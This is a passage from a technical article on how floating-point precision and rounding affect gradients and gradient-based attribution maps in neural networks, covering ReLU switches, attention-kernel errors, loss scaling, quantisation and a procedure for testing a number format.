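Attention relies on such a cancellation. Suppose a query can draw on only one key. Its attention weight $p$ is then 1 whatever the query is, so the output $o$ equals the value $v$ stored with that key, and the gradient with respect to the query must be zero. For a gradient $g$ arriving at the output, FlashAttention's backward pass computes this zero as

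$$p\,(g \cdot v - g \cdot o)$$

using the output $o$ saved in the forward pass. If rounding has made the saved $o$ differ from $v$, the query receives a gradient that it should not have. *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention* (2026), a study of training gradients, contains constructed cases of this kind, and in six of 96 the rounding broke the rule. The error arises in the forward pass but does its damage in a subtraction in the backward pass.

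Numerical analysts separate the quality of a calculation from the sensitivity of the problem. The *backward error* (unrelated to the backward pass) is the smallest change to the problem's data that would make the computed answer exactly right. *Bean* (2025) gives the rule that the error in the answer is at most about the backward error times a *condition number*, which measures how sensitive the answer is to changes in the data. If a gradient is *ill-conditioned*, meaning that it changes greatly when the activations change slightly, it can be badly wrong even when the program did every step as accurately as the format allows.

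### Why a stable output does not imply a stable gradient

Let $r_l$ be the new rounding error that layer $l$ makes, so that $\hat a_l = f_l(\hat a_{l-1}) + r_l$. The machine has in effect run a slightly different network, with a small constant added after each layer. Apart from its own rounding, the backward pass returns the exact gradient of that different network. To first order, the errors in the score and in its gradient are

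$$\hat S - S \approx \sum_l g_l^T\, r_l, \qquad \hat g_0 - g_0 \approx \sum_l \left(\frac{\partial g_l}{\partial x}\right)^{T} r_l$$

The output error depends on $g_l$, a first derivative of the score, while the gradient error depends on how fast $g_l$ changes with the input, which is a second derivative. A function with moderate first derivatives and very large second derivatives therefore has a stable output but an unstable gradient.

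The function $S(x) = x + 0.001\sin(1000x)$ shows how a small change in a single input can cause a large change in the derivative. Its graph looks like a straight line because the ripples are too small to see. Moving from $x = 0$ to $x = 0.00314$ changes the output by only 0.00314, but the derivative, $1 + \cos(1000x)$, falls from 2 to 0. Smilkov and colleagues tracked the derivative with respect to a pixel between two almost identical images and found that it fluctuated in a similar way.

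When a function has several inputs, its second derivatives form a table called the *Hessian*. The Hessian's *Frobenius norm* is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) proves that a limit on this norm also limits how far a gradient explanation can move when the input changes. Comparing outputs gives no such limit, so finding that two machines give the same class scores to six digits is little evidence that their explanation maps agree.

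### Switches

The first-order formula fails when an activation error changes the sign of a ReLU's input. The ReLU's output stays close to zero, but its derivative jumps between 0 and 1 no matter how small the error is.

A network with a single unit is enough to show it. Take $f = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ with inputs (1, 0.01, 1), weights (1, 0.4, −1) and bias −0.001, so that

$$z = 1.00 + 0.004 - 1.00 - 0.001$$

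Suppose two machines round every result to three significant digits. The first adds from left to right, while the second cancels the two large terms first:

| | Left to right | Large terms first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First step | 1.00 + 0.004 = 1.00 | 1.00 − 1.00 = 0 |
| Second step | 1.00 − 1.00 = 0 | 0 + 0.004 = 0.004 |
| Third step, giving $z$ | 0 − 0.001 = −0.001 | 0.004 − 0.001 = 0.003 |
| Output $f$ | 0 | 0.006 |
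| Gradient | (0, 0, 0) | (2, 0.8, −2) |

The outputs differ by only 0.006, but the gradient is zero for all three inputs on the first machine and nonzero for all three on the second. The second result is correct because the exact value of $z$ is 0.003.

Higher precision makes such cases rarer, because $z$ has to lie closer to zero, but it doesn't make the jump in the gradient smaller. In FP32, the same thing happens with a second input of 10⁻⁷ and a bias of −10⁻⁸. Rounding removes the term 0.4 × 10⁻⁷ when it is added to 1, and the outputs of the two machines differ by 6 × 10⁻⁸, but the gradients are again (0, 0, 0) and (2, 0.8, −2).

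The computed sign of $z$ is guaranteed to be correct only if $|z|$ is larger than the possible error given by the bound on sums. In the three-digit example, the unit roundoff is 0.005 and the magnitudes of the terms add up to 2.005, so the three additions could cause an error of up to about 0.03, ten times the true value of $z$. The relative error of such a sum has no upper limit. *Type-Based Approaches to Rounding Error Analysis* (2025) states that the relative error of a sum of products can be arbitrarily large when the exact result is zero.

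In a large network, a switch in unit $j$ changes the input gradient by

$$\pm\, g_j\, \nabla_x z_j$$

if all other units stay as they were. Here $g_j$ is the gradient arriving at that unit's output, and $\nabla_x z_j$ is the gradient of the unit's own input $z_j$ with respect to $x$. The switch therefore adds or removes everything that reaches the input through this one unit. With one unit in the network, that is the whole map. With millions, it is usually a small part of it.

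Suppose a network applies ReLU to ten million values per image, and these values follow a standard normal distribution, which has a density of about 0.4 at zero. If two machines' values differ by $d$, then about $10^7 \times 0.4 \times d$ units switch between active and inactive. A difference of 10⁻⁶, plausible for FP32, gives four switches, and a difference of 10⁻², plausible for BF16, gives 40,000. In FP64, with differences around 10⁻¹⁵, most images would have none. These assumptions are crude, and an actual count would be better. On this estimate, a ReLU network in FP32 should usually give maps that agree apart from a few small changes, while in BF16 the combined changes could be visible.

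### The derivative of ReLU at zero

ReLU has no derivative at exactly $z = 0$. The slope is 0 on the left and 1 on the right, and any value from 0 to 1 is mathematically defensible. Bertoin, Bolte and colleagues (2021), in *Numerical influence of ReLU’(0) on backpropagation*, report that PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX all used 0. In exact arithmetic the choice would hardly ever matter, because the weights for which it changes the gradient form a set of measure zero, and randomly drawn weights fall in that set with probability zero.

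Bertoin and colleagues tested whether this holds on a computer by training two copies of a small digit classifier in FP32, with the same initial weights and the same data in the same order. One copy used 0 as the derivative of ReLU at zero and the other used 1. Their weights stayed identical until iteration 65, when the input to one ReLU unit was exactly zero and the weights suddenly diverged. In FP64, the two copies did not diverge.

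They then drew random weights for several networks and checked whether the two choices gave different gradients anywhere in a dataset. This happened for about 10% to 90% of the draws in FP32, depending on the network. It happened for every draw in a 16-bit format and for none in FP64.

Those percentages can make the problem seem more common than it is, because a draw counts even if only one batch in the whole dataset is affected. For one network with three hidden layers, 40% of the FP32 draws counted, but the choice affected only 0.0002% of the individual batches. The second figure is more relevant to attribution maps, since a map usually concerns one image. However, these gradients were with respect to weights, and the weights were random rather than trained.

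The effect on training is less certain. Bertoin and colleagues originally reported that setting the derivative of ReLU at zero to 1 instead of 0 lowered accuracy by more than 10 points on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff* (Boustany, 2024) reports that a 2023 erratum revised this result and that the effect on learning is considerably smaller than first stated. A replication by Martorella and Ramírez (2023), in *[Re]: Numerical Influence of ReLU'(0) on Backpropagation* still found differences at both 16 and 32 bits, and training one of its networks, MobileNetV3, was more stable with the default derivative. This debate matters little for a map computed from fixed weights, because no differences accumulate from one training step to the next.

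If two machines both use 0 as the derivative of ReLU at zero, that choice alone doesn't make them disagree. They disagree when one computes exactly zero and the other a tiny positive number, because the first blocks the gradient and the second lets it through. Zero and a tiny negative number lead to the same result because both block the gradient.

### Ties in max-pooling

Max-pooling has a similar problem when entries in a window tie for the largest value. Boustany describes two valid derivatives for the window (1, 1, 1, 1). Machine-learning libraries usually use (1, 0, 0, 0), which assigns the whole derivative to the first tied entry. The alternative, (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), divides it equally among the tied entries. Ties are common in areas of an image with uniform colour, such as the black background of a handwritten digit.

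Boustany compared the two rules on LeNet-5, a small digit classifier, with 1,000 random draws of the weights and deterministic FP32 arithmetic on a CPU. The gradients always differed, though in exact arithmetic they should almost always agree. In 98.78% of cases the difference was between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, about the size of ordinary rounding error. In the other 1.22% it was around 10⁻³, which Boustany attributes to real ties, where the two rules send the gradient to different places.

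In a larger test on the VGG11 network, he counted only differences above a threshold. For FP32 and FP64, the threshold was the largest difference that non-deterministic GPU operations caused between two copies of the same program. The two rules differed by more than this for 46.67% of the batches in FP32 and for none in FP64. With a 16-bit format, the difference exceeded the threshold for every batch, but he took that threshold from a comparison of ReLU derivatives, so the 16-bit and 32-bit figures are not strictly comparable. As in the study by Bertoin and colleagues, the gradients are with respect to randomly drawn weights.

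Two machines that run the same library use the same rule for breaking ties, so an exact tie on both is harmless. A near-tie is a risk because rounding can decide it differently on each machine. If two neighbouring activations are 0.7000000 and 0.7000001 on one machine and swapped on the other, the pooled output is the same, but the whole gradient for that window moves to the neighbour. Unlike a ReLU switch, this changes where the gradient goes but not how much of it passes through the layer. In the last pooling layer of a VGG network, neighbouring cells lie 16 pixels apart in the input image, so the effect on the map can extend beyond one pixel, although the areas that feed the two cells overlap heavily.

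When ReLU comes just before max pooling, many windows contain only zeros. These are probably the most common ties, and they are harmless. Pooling passes the gradient to the first zero, but ReLU's derivative there is 0, so no gradient from that window reaches the input, whichever entry is chosen.

### When smooth activation functions help

*Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) describes the instability of gradients geometrically. All inputs with the same score form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. The more sharply the surface bends, the further a small step along it can turn the gradient, even though the score stays constant. A ReLU network's surface consists of flat pieces joined at kinks, where the curvature is infinite.

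Replacing ReLU with *softplus* rounds off the kinks:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1 + e^{\beta z}\right)$$

A large $\beta$ gives almost exactly ReLU, and a small one gives a gentle bend. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that, for two inputs $p$ and $p_0$ on the same surface and close to each other, the gradients $h$, scaled to length 1, satisfy

$$\lVert h(p) - h(p_0)\rVert \le \beta\, C\, d(p, p_0)$$

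where $d$ is the distance measured along the surface and $C$ depends on the weights. The theorem assumes that the unscaled gradient does not come too close to zero.

The one-unit network shows what this means for rounding. With softplus, the derivative of $f$ with respect to the first input is $2/(1 + e^{-\beta z})$, and the two machines get:

| Activation function | First machine, $z = -0.001$ | Second machine, $z = 0.003$ |
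| --- | --- | --- |
| Softplus, $\beta = 1$ | 0.9995 | 1.0015 |
| Softplus, $\beta = 100$ | 0.950 | 1.149 |
| Softplus, $\beta = 1{,}000$ | 0.538 | 1.905 |
| Softplus, $\beta = 10{,}000$ | 0.0001 | 2.000 |
| ReLU | 0 | 2 |

The slope of softplus rises from 0 to 1 over a range of $z$ roughly $1/\beta$ wide, so smoothing helps when the rounding error is much smaller than $1/\beta$. With $\beta = 1$ the two machines differ by 0.2%, but with $\beta = 10{,}000$ softplus is no better than ReLU. The slopes of GELU and SiLU, smooth functions common in language models, change over a range of about 1, so an error of 10⁻⁶ in $z$ changes their derivative by less than 10⁻⁶.

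Smooth functions remove the jumps, but they don't guarantee a stable gradient. The constant $C$ can be very large, and in a deep network the error from each layer still passes through the Jacobians of all the layers before it.

Dombrowski and colleagues measured changes in explanations, but they altered the images on purpose. For each of six explanation methods, they used a few thousand steps of gradient descent on each of 100 images to find a barely visible change that made its explanation map resemble that of a different image. The classifications stayed the same, and the class probabilities hardly changed. Rounding errors are not optimized to alter the map, so these experiments show how unstable a map can be but don't predict how much it will change when somebody recomputes it on another GPU.

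The gap between the two can be large. For a change of length $\varepsilon$ in a random direction among $d$ inputs, the root-mean-square change in the gradient is, to first order,

$$\frac{\varepsilon\,\lVert H\rVert_F}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $\lVert H\rVert_F$ is the Frobenius norm of the Hessian. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so $\sqrt{d}$ is about 388. If nearly all the curvature lies in one direction, a deliberate change along that direction moves the gradient about 388 times as far as a typical random change of the same length. Rounding errors are not truly random, and they enter at every layer and not only at the input, so this is no more than a guide to why an attack can succeed on a network whose maps hardly vary between machines.

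Dombrowski and colleagues also propose replacing ReLU with softplus only while computing the explanation, and find that $\beta$ around 1 works well. The swap makes maps harder to manipulate, as does the averaging in SmoothGrad, and by the same argument it should make them less sensitive to rounding. But the explanation is then the gradient of a different function. In the one-unit example, both machines compute a gradient of about 1 for the first input, although the exact gradient of the original network is 2.

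## Choosing a precision for the backward pass

How far a gradient drifts depends on the network's sensitivity and on the size of the rounding errors, which the number format determines. Many models now run in 16-bit formats by default, and an explanation program that loads such a model also computes its gradients in 16 bits unless someone changes the setting. Most of the evidence on how this affects gradients comes from training, and very little comes from attribution maps.

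### Mixed precision and loss scaling

In mixed precision, a framework typically runs matrix products and convolutions in a 16-bit format and keeps softmax, normalisation and long sums in FP32. Each operation normally uses the same format in the backward pass as in the forward pass. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (Qiu and Yao, 2025) explains that training programs also keep an FP32 copy of the weights because a small update would be rounded away when added to a 16-bit weight. A program that only computes explanations doesn't update the weights, so it doesn't need this copy.

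FP16 and BF16 fail in different ways. In FP16, numbers with a magnitude below about 3 × 10⁻⁸ become zero (*underflow*), and numbers whose magnitude rounds above 65,504 become infinite (*overflow*). If a later step subtracts infinity from infinity, the result is NaN ("not a number"), and a single NaN can spread through the whole map.

BF16 has a wider range than FP16, so it rarely underflows or overflows, but it rounds more coarsely. FP16 failures often leave visible traces such as zeros or NaNs, while a BF16 map with large errors looks like any other map.

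*Loss scaling* protects FP16 gradients from underflow. The program multiplies the score by a constant $K$ before the backward pass and divides the finished gradient by $K$:

$$\nabla S_c = \frac{1}{K}\,\nabla (K S_c)$$

A gradient entry of 10⁻⁸ would become zero in FP16. Scaling by $K = 65{,}536$ raises it to 6.6 × 10⁻⁴, which FP16 can represent at full precision. Because this $K$ is a power of two, the multiplication adds no rounding error within the normal range. The later division by $K$ has to happen in FP32, or the entry becomes zero again. $K$ can also be too large. If another entry in the backward pass equals 2, scaling turns it into 131,072, which overflows in FP16.

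Training libraries adjust $K$ automatically and undo the scaling before they update the weights. An explanation script has no update step, so it has to undo the scaling itself. Loss scaling also can't correct errors from the forward pass. If an activation has overflowed or a derivative has already rounded to zero, multiplying the score by $K$ doesn't recover the lost value.

### Probabilities close to 1

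Derivatives often round to zero because the program explains a probability and the model is very confident. For a classifier with a single logit $z$,

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},\qquad \frac{\partial p}{\partial x_i} = p\,(1 - p)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_i}$$

Once the stored $p$ rounds to 1, the computed $1 - p$ is zero, and so is the entire map. The gradient of the logit, $\partial z/\partial x_i$, is unaffected. If the program computes $p$ accurately and then rounds it once, this happens at the following points:

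| Format of $p$ | Smallest logit at which $p$ rounds to 1 | True value of $1 - p$ there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BF16 | 6.2 | 2.0 × 10⁻³ |
| FP16 | 8.3 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| FP32 | 17.3 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| FP64 | 37.4 | 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

A model that is 99.9% certain therefore gives an empty map if the program stores the probability in BF16.

With softmax the map may not be empty, which makes the error harder to notice. The derivative of $p_c$ is $p_c(1 - p_c)$ with respect to its own logit and $-p_c\,p_j$ with respect to another class's logit. Suppose class $c$ has logit 20 and the only other class has logit 0. The exact derivatives are 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ and −2.1 × 10⁻⁹. In FP32, $p_c$ rounds to 1 but the other probability stays nonzero, so the computed derivatives are 0 and −2.1 × 10⁻⁹. The map then lacks the gradient of the class it should explain and shows only the other class's gradient, with its sign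 reversed. In FP16 the small probability also rounds to zero, so the map is empty with or without loss scaling.

Differentiating the logit solves this, but differentiating the logarithm of the probability doesn't, because its derivative with respect to the class's own logit is $1 - p_c$. With a single logit, the maps for the probability and the logit differ only by the factor $p(1-p)$, so the relative importance of the inputs stays the same. With several classes, the logit ignores the competing classes. The difference between two logits includes one competitor and doesn't saturate. Someone who needs the probability itself can do the last step in FP32 or FP64 and compute $1 - p$ as $1/(1 + e^{z})$, which avoids the subtraction.

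### Infinite or undefined attributions in FP16

In *XU-RS*, Achara, Sultana and colleagues (2026) explain a language model's uncertainty about its answers to medical multiple-choice questions. They use expected gradients, which resembles integrated gradients but averages over many baselines and random points between baseline and input. One attribution calculation with Llama-2-7B gave non-finite values (infinities or NaNs) in FP16 but finite values in BF16.

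Achara and colleagues don't explain why FP16 failed. BF16's only advantage over FP16 is its wider range, since it is less precise, so the most likely cause is overflow, or perhaps underflow followed by division by zero. FP16 doesn't always fail, since they used it for their main attributions with another model, SmolLM3-3B. They don't report how close the BF16 values were to FP32, so the case shows only that BF16 avoided the failure.

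### BF16 gradients in Gemma-4

A November 2026 preprint by Lee shows how inaccurate finite BF16 gradients can be in Gemma-4, a family of Google language models that also accept images. The main prompts asked the model to locate a lesion in two or three CT scans. They were 2,400 to 3,600 tokens long, and most of the tokens were image patches. Lee computed the gradient of the loss on the correct answer with respect to LoRA weights, which are small trainable matrices added to a model to fine-tune it with less memory and compute.

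Lee measured the agreement between BF16 and FP32 gradients by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 if two gradients point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The 48 layers of Gemma-4-12B were divided into six blocks. On CT prompts, the median similarity was at least 0.98 in blocks 4 to 6, nearest the output, but only 0.02 and 0.01 in the two blocks nearest the input. Repeating the BF16 calculation gave almost the same gradient each time, with a similarity of at least 0.9989, so repeated runs would not have revealed the disagreement with FP32.

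The length of the prompt mattered as well as the images:

| Model | Prompt | BF16–FP32 similarity in the lowest layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-4-12B | Text, 200–350 tokens | Median about 0.7 |
| Gemma-4-12B | Text, about 730 tokens | Median 0.48 |
| Gemma-4-12B | Text, about 2,260 tokens | −0.47 to 0.36, median −0.13 |
| Gemma-4-31B | CT scans | −0.41 to 0.04 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Ordinary photographs | −0.04 to 0.15 |
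| Qwen3.8-27B | CT scans | 0.67 to 0.93 |

Short prompts were generally safer, but 3 of 25 still fell below 0.1. Lee has no explanation for why Qwen3.8-27B, a model from another developer, does so much better. In the tests on Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, the BF16 and FP32 runs used the same weights, compressed to 4 bits.

When two formats disagree, the more precise one isn't automatically right, because the gradient may be too sensitive for both. Lee therefore tested the FP32 gradient with artificial noise. In the forward pass, the program multiplied each number $h$ in each layer's output except the last layer's by a random factor close to 1:

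$$h \;\rightarrow\; h\,(1 + \sigma\varepsilon),\qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1)$$

It then compared the gradient in layers 0 to 11 with the noise-free one, using five CT prompts:

| Noise $\sigma$ | Runs with similarity above 0.9 |
| --- | --- |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 25 of 25 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 8 of 10 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 3 of 10 |
| 10⁻³ | 1 of 10 |

FP32 rounding error is about 10⁻⁷, so FP32 is a usable reference here. The BF16 activations differed from the FP32 ones by 0.3% to 1.3%, which is 30 to 130 times the noise that spoiled most of the gradients. Lee did not test TF32, but its unit roundoff of 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ is also in the range where most runs failed, so TF32 is probably not safe for these prompts either.

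The noise has to imitate rounding for this test to be fair. In an earlier version, Lee scaled the noise to the typical size of all of a token's numbers, so small numbers received far more noise than rounding would give them, and the gradient changed badly even at $\sigma = 10^{-7}$.

To find the source, Lee followed the gradients from the loss down through the layers. On image prompts, their median similarity was still 0.96 at layer 21, but it fell to 0.6 at layer 19 and 0.2 at layer 17. Lee then backpropagated one fixed gradient from layer 21 to layer 11, using BF16 activations in only some of the layers. The median similarity fell to 0.07 when only layers 19 to 21 used BF16, but it was 0.93 for layers 15 to 18 alone and 0.99 for layers 12 to 14 alone.

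The sensitive parts of layers 19 to 21 were the MLPs (the sublayers that process each token separately) at image-patch positions. Replacing their results with zero raised the task loss only from 0.653 to 0.697, so they contributed little to the output, but they passed on a very large gradient. In one prompt, a single dark patch near the edge of the scan, away from the lesion, accounted for 54% of the squared size of the gradient arriving at layer 11.

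Running only the backward pass in FP32 did not help, because the resulting gradient still had a similarity of at least 0.996 to the BF16 gradient. Both passes would have to run in FP32.

For training, Lee found a remedy that takes less compute: blocking the gradient through those MLPs at the image patches. This lowered the average validation loss from 0.336 to 0.296, and all four training runs with the change did better than all four without it. The method is unsuitable for explanations because the result is no longer the model's gradient.

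### What this implies for attribution maps

The evidence is limited to one single-author preprint, and the search for the source used only five to ten image prompts on one model. Lee measured gradients with respect to LoRA weights and *hidden states*, the activations passed between layers, but did not compute attribution maps.

The hidden-state gradients are nevertheless close to the ones needed to explain a language model's input, which are computed a few layers further down, at the vectors that represent the tokens. If BF16 and FP32 already disagree at layer 17, they will probably disagree at those vectors too. BF16 maps of long prompts to Gemma-4 are therefore suspect until someone has checked them, though explanations based on the upper layers are much less at risk.

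The similarity values don't apply to maps. Lee differentiated the loss for a whole answer, whereas many explanations use the gradient of a single logit. A map also reduces thousands of numbers per token to one score, often without a sign. For example, two exactly opposite gradients have a similarity of −1 but give identical plain saliency maps.

Even an accurate gradient can be a poor explanation. Lee changed the LoRA weights by small steps along the FP32 gradient and compared the actual and predicted changes in the loss. At a step length of 10⁻⁴, the loss fell by less than a fifth of the predicted amount for two of five prompts and rose for another. If input gradients behave the same way, FP32 makes the map reproducible, but it still describes only very small changes to the input.

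### Errors inside the attention kernel

In Gemma-4, the activations caused the problem. Two studies of FlashAttention, both about training, describe errors that come from the attention kernel itself and bias the gradients.

Training the small language model GPT-2 with BF16 FlashAttention sometimes suddenly collapses. Qiu and Yao traced this to the attention output that FlashAttention saves for the backward pass. In the affected layer, the sums behind this output contained several large negative terms, and BF16 rounding repeatedly pushed the total in the same direction. The resulting gradient errors did not cancel, so they added up over many training steps. Recomputing the stored output in FP32 for the backward pass made training stable.

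*Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention* describes a second error, which occurs even when the stored output is exact. The gradient for a query is a weighted sum of the keys, and the weights add up to zero, so anything that all keys have in common should cancel. Rounding the weights to BF16 can break this. In an example from *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention*, four keys share a coordinate of 65,536, the sum carries a factor of 1/8, and the weights are $1 + \eta$, $-1$, $-\eta$ and 0, with $\eta = 3/1024$. The exact gradient in that coordinate is

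$$\frac{65536}{8}\,\big((1 + \eta) - 1 - \eta + 0\big) = 0$$

BF16 rounds $1 + \eta$ to 1 and stores the other weights exactly, which gives

$$\frac{65536}{8}\,\big(1 - 1 - \eta + 0\big) = -24$$

Adding the products in FP32 doesn't help, because the error is already in the weights.

The study measured these errors against FP64 on eight sets of attention inputs from a model with 450 million parameters. They came from two layers in which the keys had grown very large:

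| Attention calculation | Median error, query gradient | Median error, key gradient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FlashAttention-3 | 773% | 86% |
| With the forward rounding repaired | 219% | 13% |
| With the zero sum restored as well | 0.34% | 0.37% |
| FP32 attention | 0.38% | 0.37% |

These are extreme cases from a training run that was going wrong. In models trained with accurate attention gradients, FlashAttention-3 was as accurate as another BF16 kernel. A model can also train normally with inaccurate gradients. The version with only the forward repair finished training without a collapse, despite the 219% error.

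A more precise backward pass helped here. Recomputing it in FP32 for just the two affected layers, with the forward pass unchanged, shrank the model's overall gradient more than a hundredfold. The result for Gemma-4 was the opposite, so both passes are worth testing in FP32 before choosing one.

### Maps in 16 bits and maps from quantised models

Direct comparisons of attribution maps computed in different formats are rare. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) compares FP16 and FP32 for the image classifier ResNet-50 on 500 photographs. Its method hides random parts of an image and records how the class probability changes, so it has no backward pass. When both formats used the same random masks, the FP16 and FP32 maps had an average correlation of 0.99999.

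Individual maps could still differ enough to affect their measured quality. One common quality score is computed by removing or restoring pixels in order of importance and tracking the class probability. Computing the map in FP16 changed this score by 0.4% on average and by 26% at worst. Just saving a finished FP32 map in FP16 changed it by up to 45%, perhaps because rounding creates ties in the pixel order. These results suggest that FP16 is usually accurate enough for this model's forward pass, but they don't show whether it is accurate enough for the gradients.

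*Strengthening Interpretability* (2024) mentions an informal observation that maps from guided integrated gradients, a variant that chooses its path from baseline to input as it goes, looked starkly different on a GPU and a CPU. The follow-up experiment compressed the images but did not vary the arithmetic, so the cause remains unknown.

*Quantisation* stores a model's weights in very few bits, often as 8-bit or 4-bit integers. This changes the weights, and so changes the function being differentiated. The maps of the original and quantised models can therefore differ even when both are computed exactly, so this difference is not part of the noise floor.

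Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026), in *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, measured how large that difference can be. They quantised the weights of five image classifiers and compared Grad-CAM maps with those of the FP32 originals on two tasks with two classes each:

| Network | Mean correlation, 8-bit weights | Mean correlation, 4-bit weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VGG19 | 0.982 | 0.958 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.977 | 0.975 |
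| ResNet18 | 0.878 | 0.715 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.811 | 0.748 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.670 | 0.593 |

Quantisation reduced accuracy only slightly, so accuracy is a poor guide to whether the maps have changed. Removing and restoring the highlighted regions affected the predictions about as much for the quantised models as for the originals. The maps therefore seem to describe their own models about equally well before and after quantisation.

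*Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (Singh and Sajjad, 2025) applied integrated gradients to neurons in language models and counted those with high scores. In Mistral-7B the count fell from 1,487 with 16-bit weights to 1,113 with 4-bit weights, while in the smaller Qwen-3B it rose from 4,693 to 4,942. These counts don't show whether the same neurons scored highly at both precisions, and the study did not compare input maps. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) reports that quantisation made importance scores less faithful on average, but these were scores the models wrote out when asked, not gradients.

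Converting FP32 weights to BF16 changes the model because it rounds nearly all the weights, whereas converting published BF16 weights to FP32 or FP64 is exact.

### Which format to use, and how to test it

FP32 for both passes, with TF32 switched off, is a sensible default for a map that others will need to reproduce. It needs about twice the memory of a 16-bit format. For example, fine-tuning Gemma-4-12B took 49 GB in FP32 and 25 GB in BF16. BF16 is suitable for quick exploration and for models that don't otherwise fit in memory, provided it passes a test on a sample. FP16 is eight times as precise as BF16 and can be the better choice if nothing overflows and loss scaling prevents underflow. FP64 is slow on many GPUs, so it is mainly useful for reference runs and gradients too sensitive for FP32.

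The following test adapts Lee's method to attribution maps. The sample size is a rule of thumb.

1. Choose about twenty inputs. Include the longest ones and those on which the model is most confident, because errors are most likely there.
2. Compute reference maps in FP64, on a CPU if necessary, or in FP32 if the model is too large. Start from the same stored weights as the ordinary run and convert them upwards. FlashAttention kernels generally accept only low-precision inputs, so the reference needs attention built from ordinary matrix products.
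3. If the reference is in FP32, repeat it with random relative noise of 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ on every number in the layer outputs. If the maps change noticeably, FP32 is not reliable enough, and at least part of the sample needs FP64.
4. Compute the maps in the cheaper format with the same baselines, steps and random draws. Look for infinities, NaNs and zeros that the reference doesn't have, then compare the signed scores before any rescaling for display. For integrated gradients, also check completeness. Achara and colleagues warn that this check can miss errors that cancel.
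5. Judge the format by its worst maps as well as the average, since a few bad maps barely affect the mean.
6. If the cheaper format fails, run the backward pass in FP32 on the stored low-precision activations. If the maps now match the reference, the forward pass can stay in 16 bits. If they don't, try FP32 for both passes.

The test is worth repeating after switching to another model or attention kernel, or to much longer inputs. In Gemma-4-12B, a test on 300-token prompts would have made BF16 look far safer than it was at 2,000 tokens.

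## Choosing an explanation method that tolerates rounding

The explanation method determines how much of a gradient error reaches the attribution map. Plain saliency uses a single gradient, so its map carries that gradient's error, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad average the errors of many gradients. Guided Integrated Gradients uses each gradient to choose where to compute the next one, so a small error can grow. Most of this follows from the formulas, and measurements are scarce. The only published comparison of gradient-based maps on two kinds of processor seems to be a remark about how different the maps looked.

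### Methods that use one gradient

Let $E_i$ be the error in the derivative with respect to input $i$. Plain saliency takes the absolute value of the derivative, so its score is off by at most $|E_i|$. If the true derivative is zero, the score is $|E_i|$, which is never negative, so averaging the maps of repeated runs doesn't cancel the errors.

Gradient times input multiplies the error in each derivative by the input, giving $x_iE_i$. The relative error of each score stays the same, and inputs equal to zero score zero on every machine. But the relative error can grow when a program adds up scores, as it usually does for text, where thousands of coordinates represent one token. Suppose a token has two coordinates, 10 and −10, with derivatives 0.500 and 0.499. Its score is 5.00 − 4.99 = 0.01. An error that raises the first derivative by 0.2%, to 0.501, doubles the score to 0.02.

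### Averages of many gradients

Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad both average multiple gradients. If each entry of $n$ gradients has a typical error $s$ and the errors are independent, each entry of the average has a typical error of $s/\sqrt{n}$. Averaging 100 gradients would then reduce the typical error tenfold.

Rounding errors need not be independent, because the same kernels process nearly the same numbers each time. If all $n$ gradients share a fraction $\rho$ of the error variance, the typical error of the average is

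$$s\,\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

| Gradients averaged | Independent errors | 1% of variance shared | 10% of variance shared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $s$ | $s$ | $s$ |
| 25 | 0.20 $s$ | 0.22 $s$ | 0.37 $s$ |
| 100 | 0.10 $s$ | 0.14 $s$ | 0.33 $s$ |
| 400 | 0.05 $s$ | 0.11 $s$ | 0.32 $s$ |

With a tenth of the variance shared, going from 25 to 400 gradients takes sixteen times the work and hardly helps.

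Attention in BF16 is a likely source of shared errors. According to the derivation in *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention*, the query-gradient error in bad cases is mostly a multiple of the average key. The average key probably changes little between neighbouring points on the path, so these errors lie along nearly the same line and cancel only if their signs vary. Two machines with the same kernel could make the same error and produce the same wrong map, and only a reference run would reveal the error.

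The averaging itself can add an error. Suppose every gradient entry equals 1 and a program keeps the running total in BF16. The total stops growing at 256, because BF16 can't represent 257 and rounds it to 256. After 300 steps the computed average is 0.85 instead of 1. FP16 has the same problem at 2,048, so the program should keep the total in FP32 even if the gradients are in 16 bits.

SmoothGrad's averaging also makes small differences from ReLU switches more common and large ones much rarer. Suppose rounding flips an important unit in 0.1% of gradients, and each flip changes the gradient by $J$. With plain saliency, one map in a thousand changes by $J$. With 50 SmoothGrad copies, about 5% of maps contain a flip, but one flip changes the average by only $J/50$.

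Averaging gradients can shrink the signal as well as the error. If a derivative swings between about −1 and 1 and averages 0.1, an error of 0.01 per gradient is 1% of the typical derivative. Averaging 100 gradients reduces the error to 0.001, which is still 1% of the result. The version of SmoothGrad that averages absolute values keeps positive and negative derivatives from cancelling, but like plain saliency, it can't average errors away where the true derivative is zero.

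In integrated gradients, much of the path may add rounding error while contributing little to the total. In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) followed one image from a black baseline to its full brightness. Over the last 70% of the path, the output hardly changed, but the gradient stayed large. Large positive and negative contributions cancel there, and each adds its own rounding error.

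### Grad-CAM

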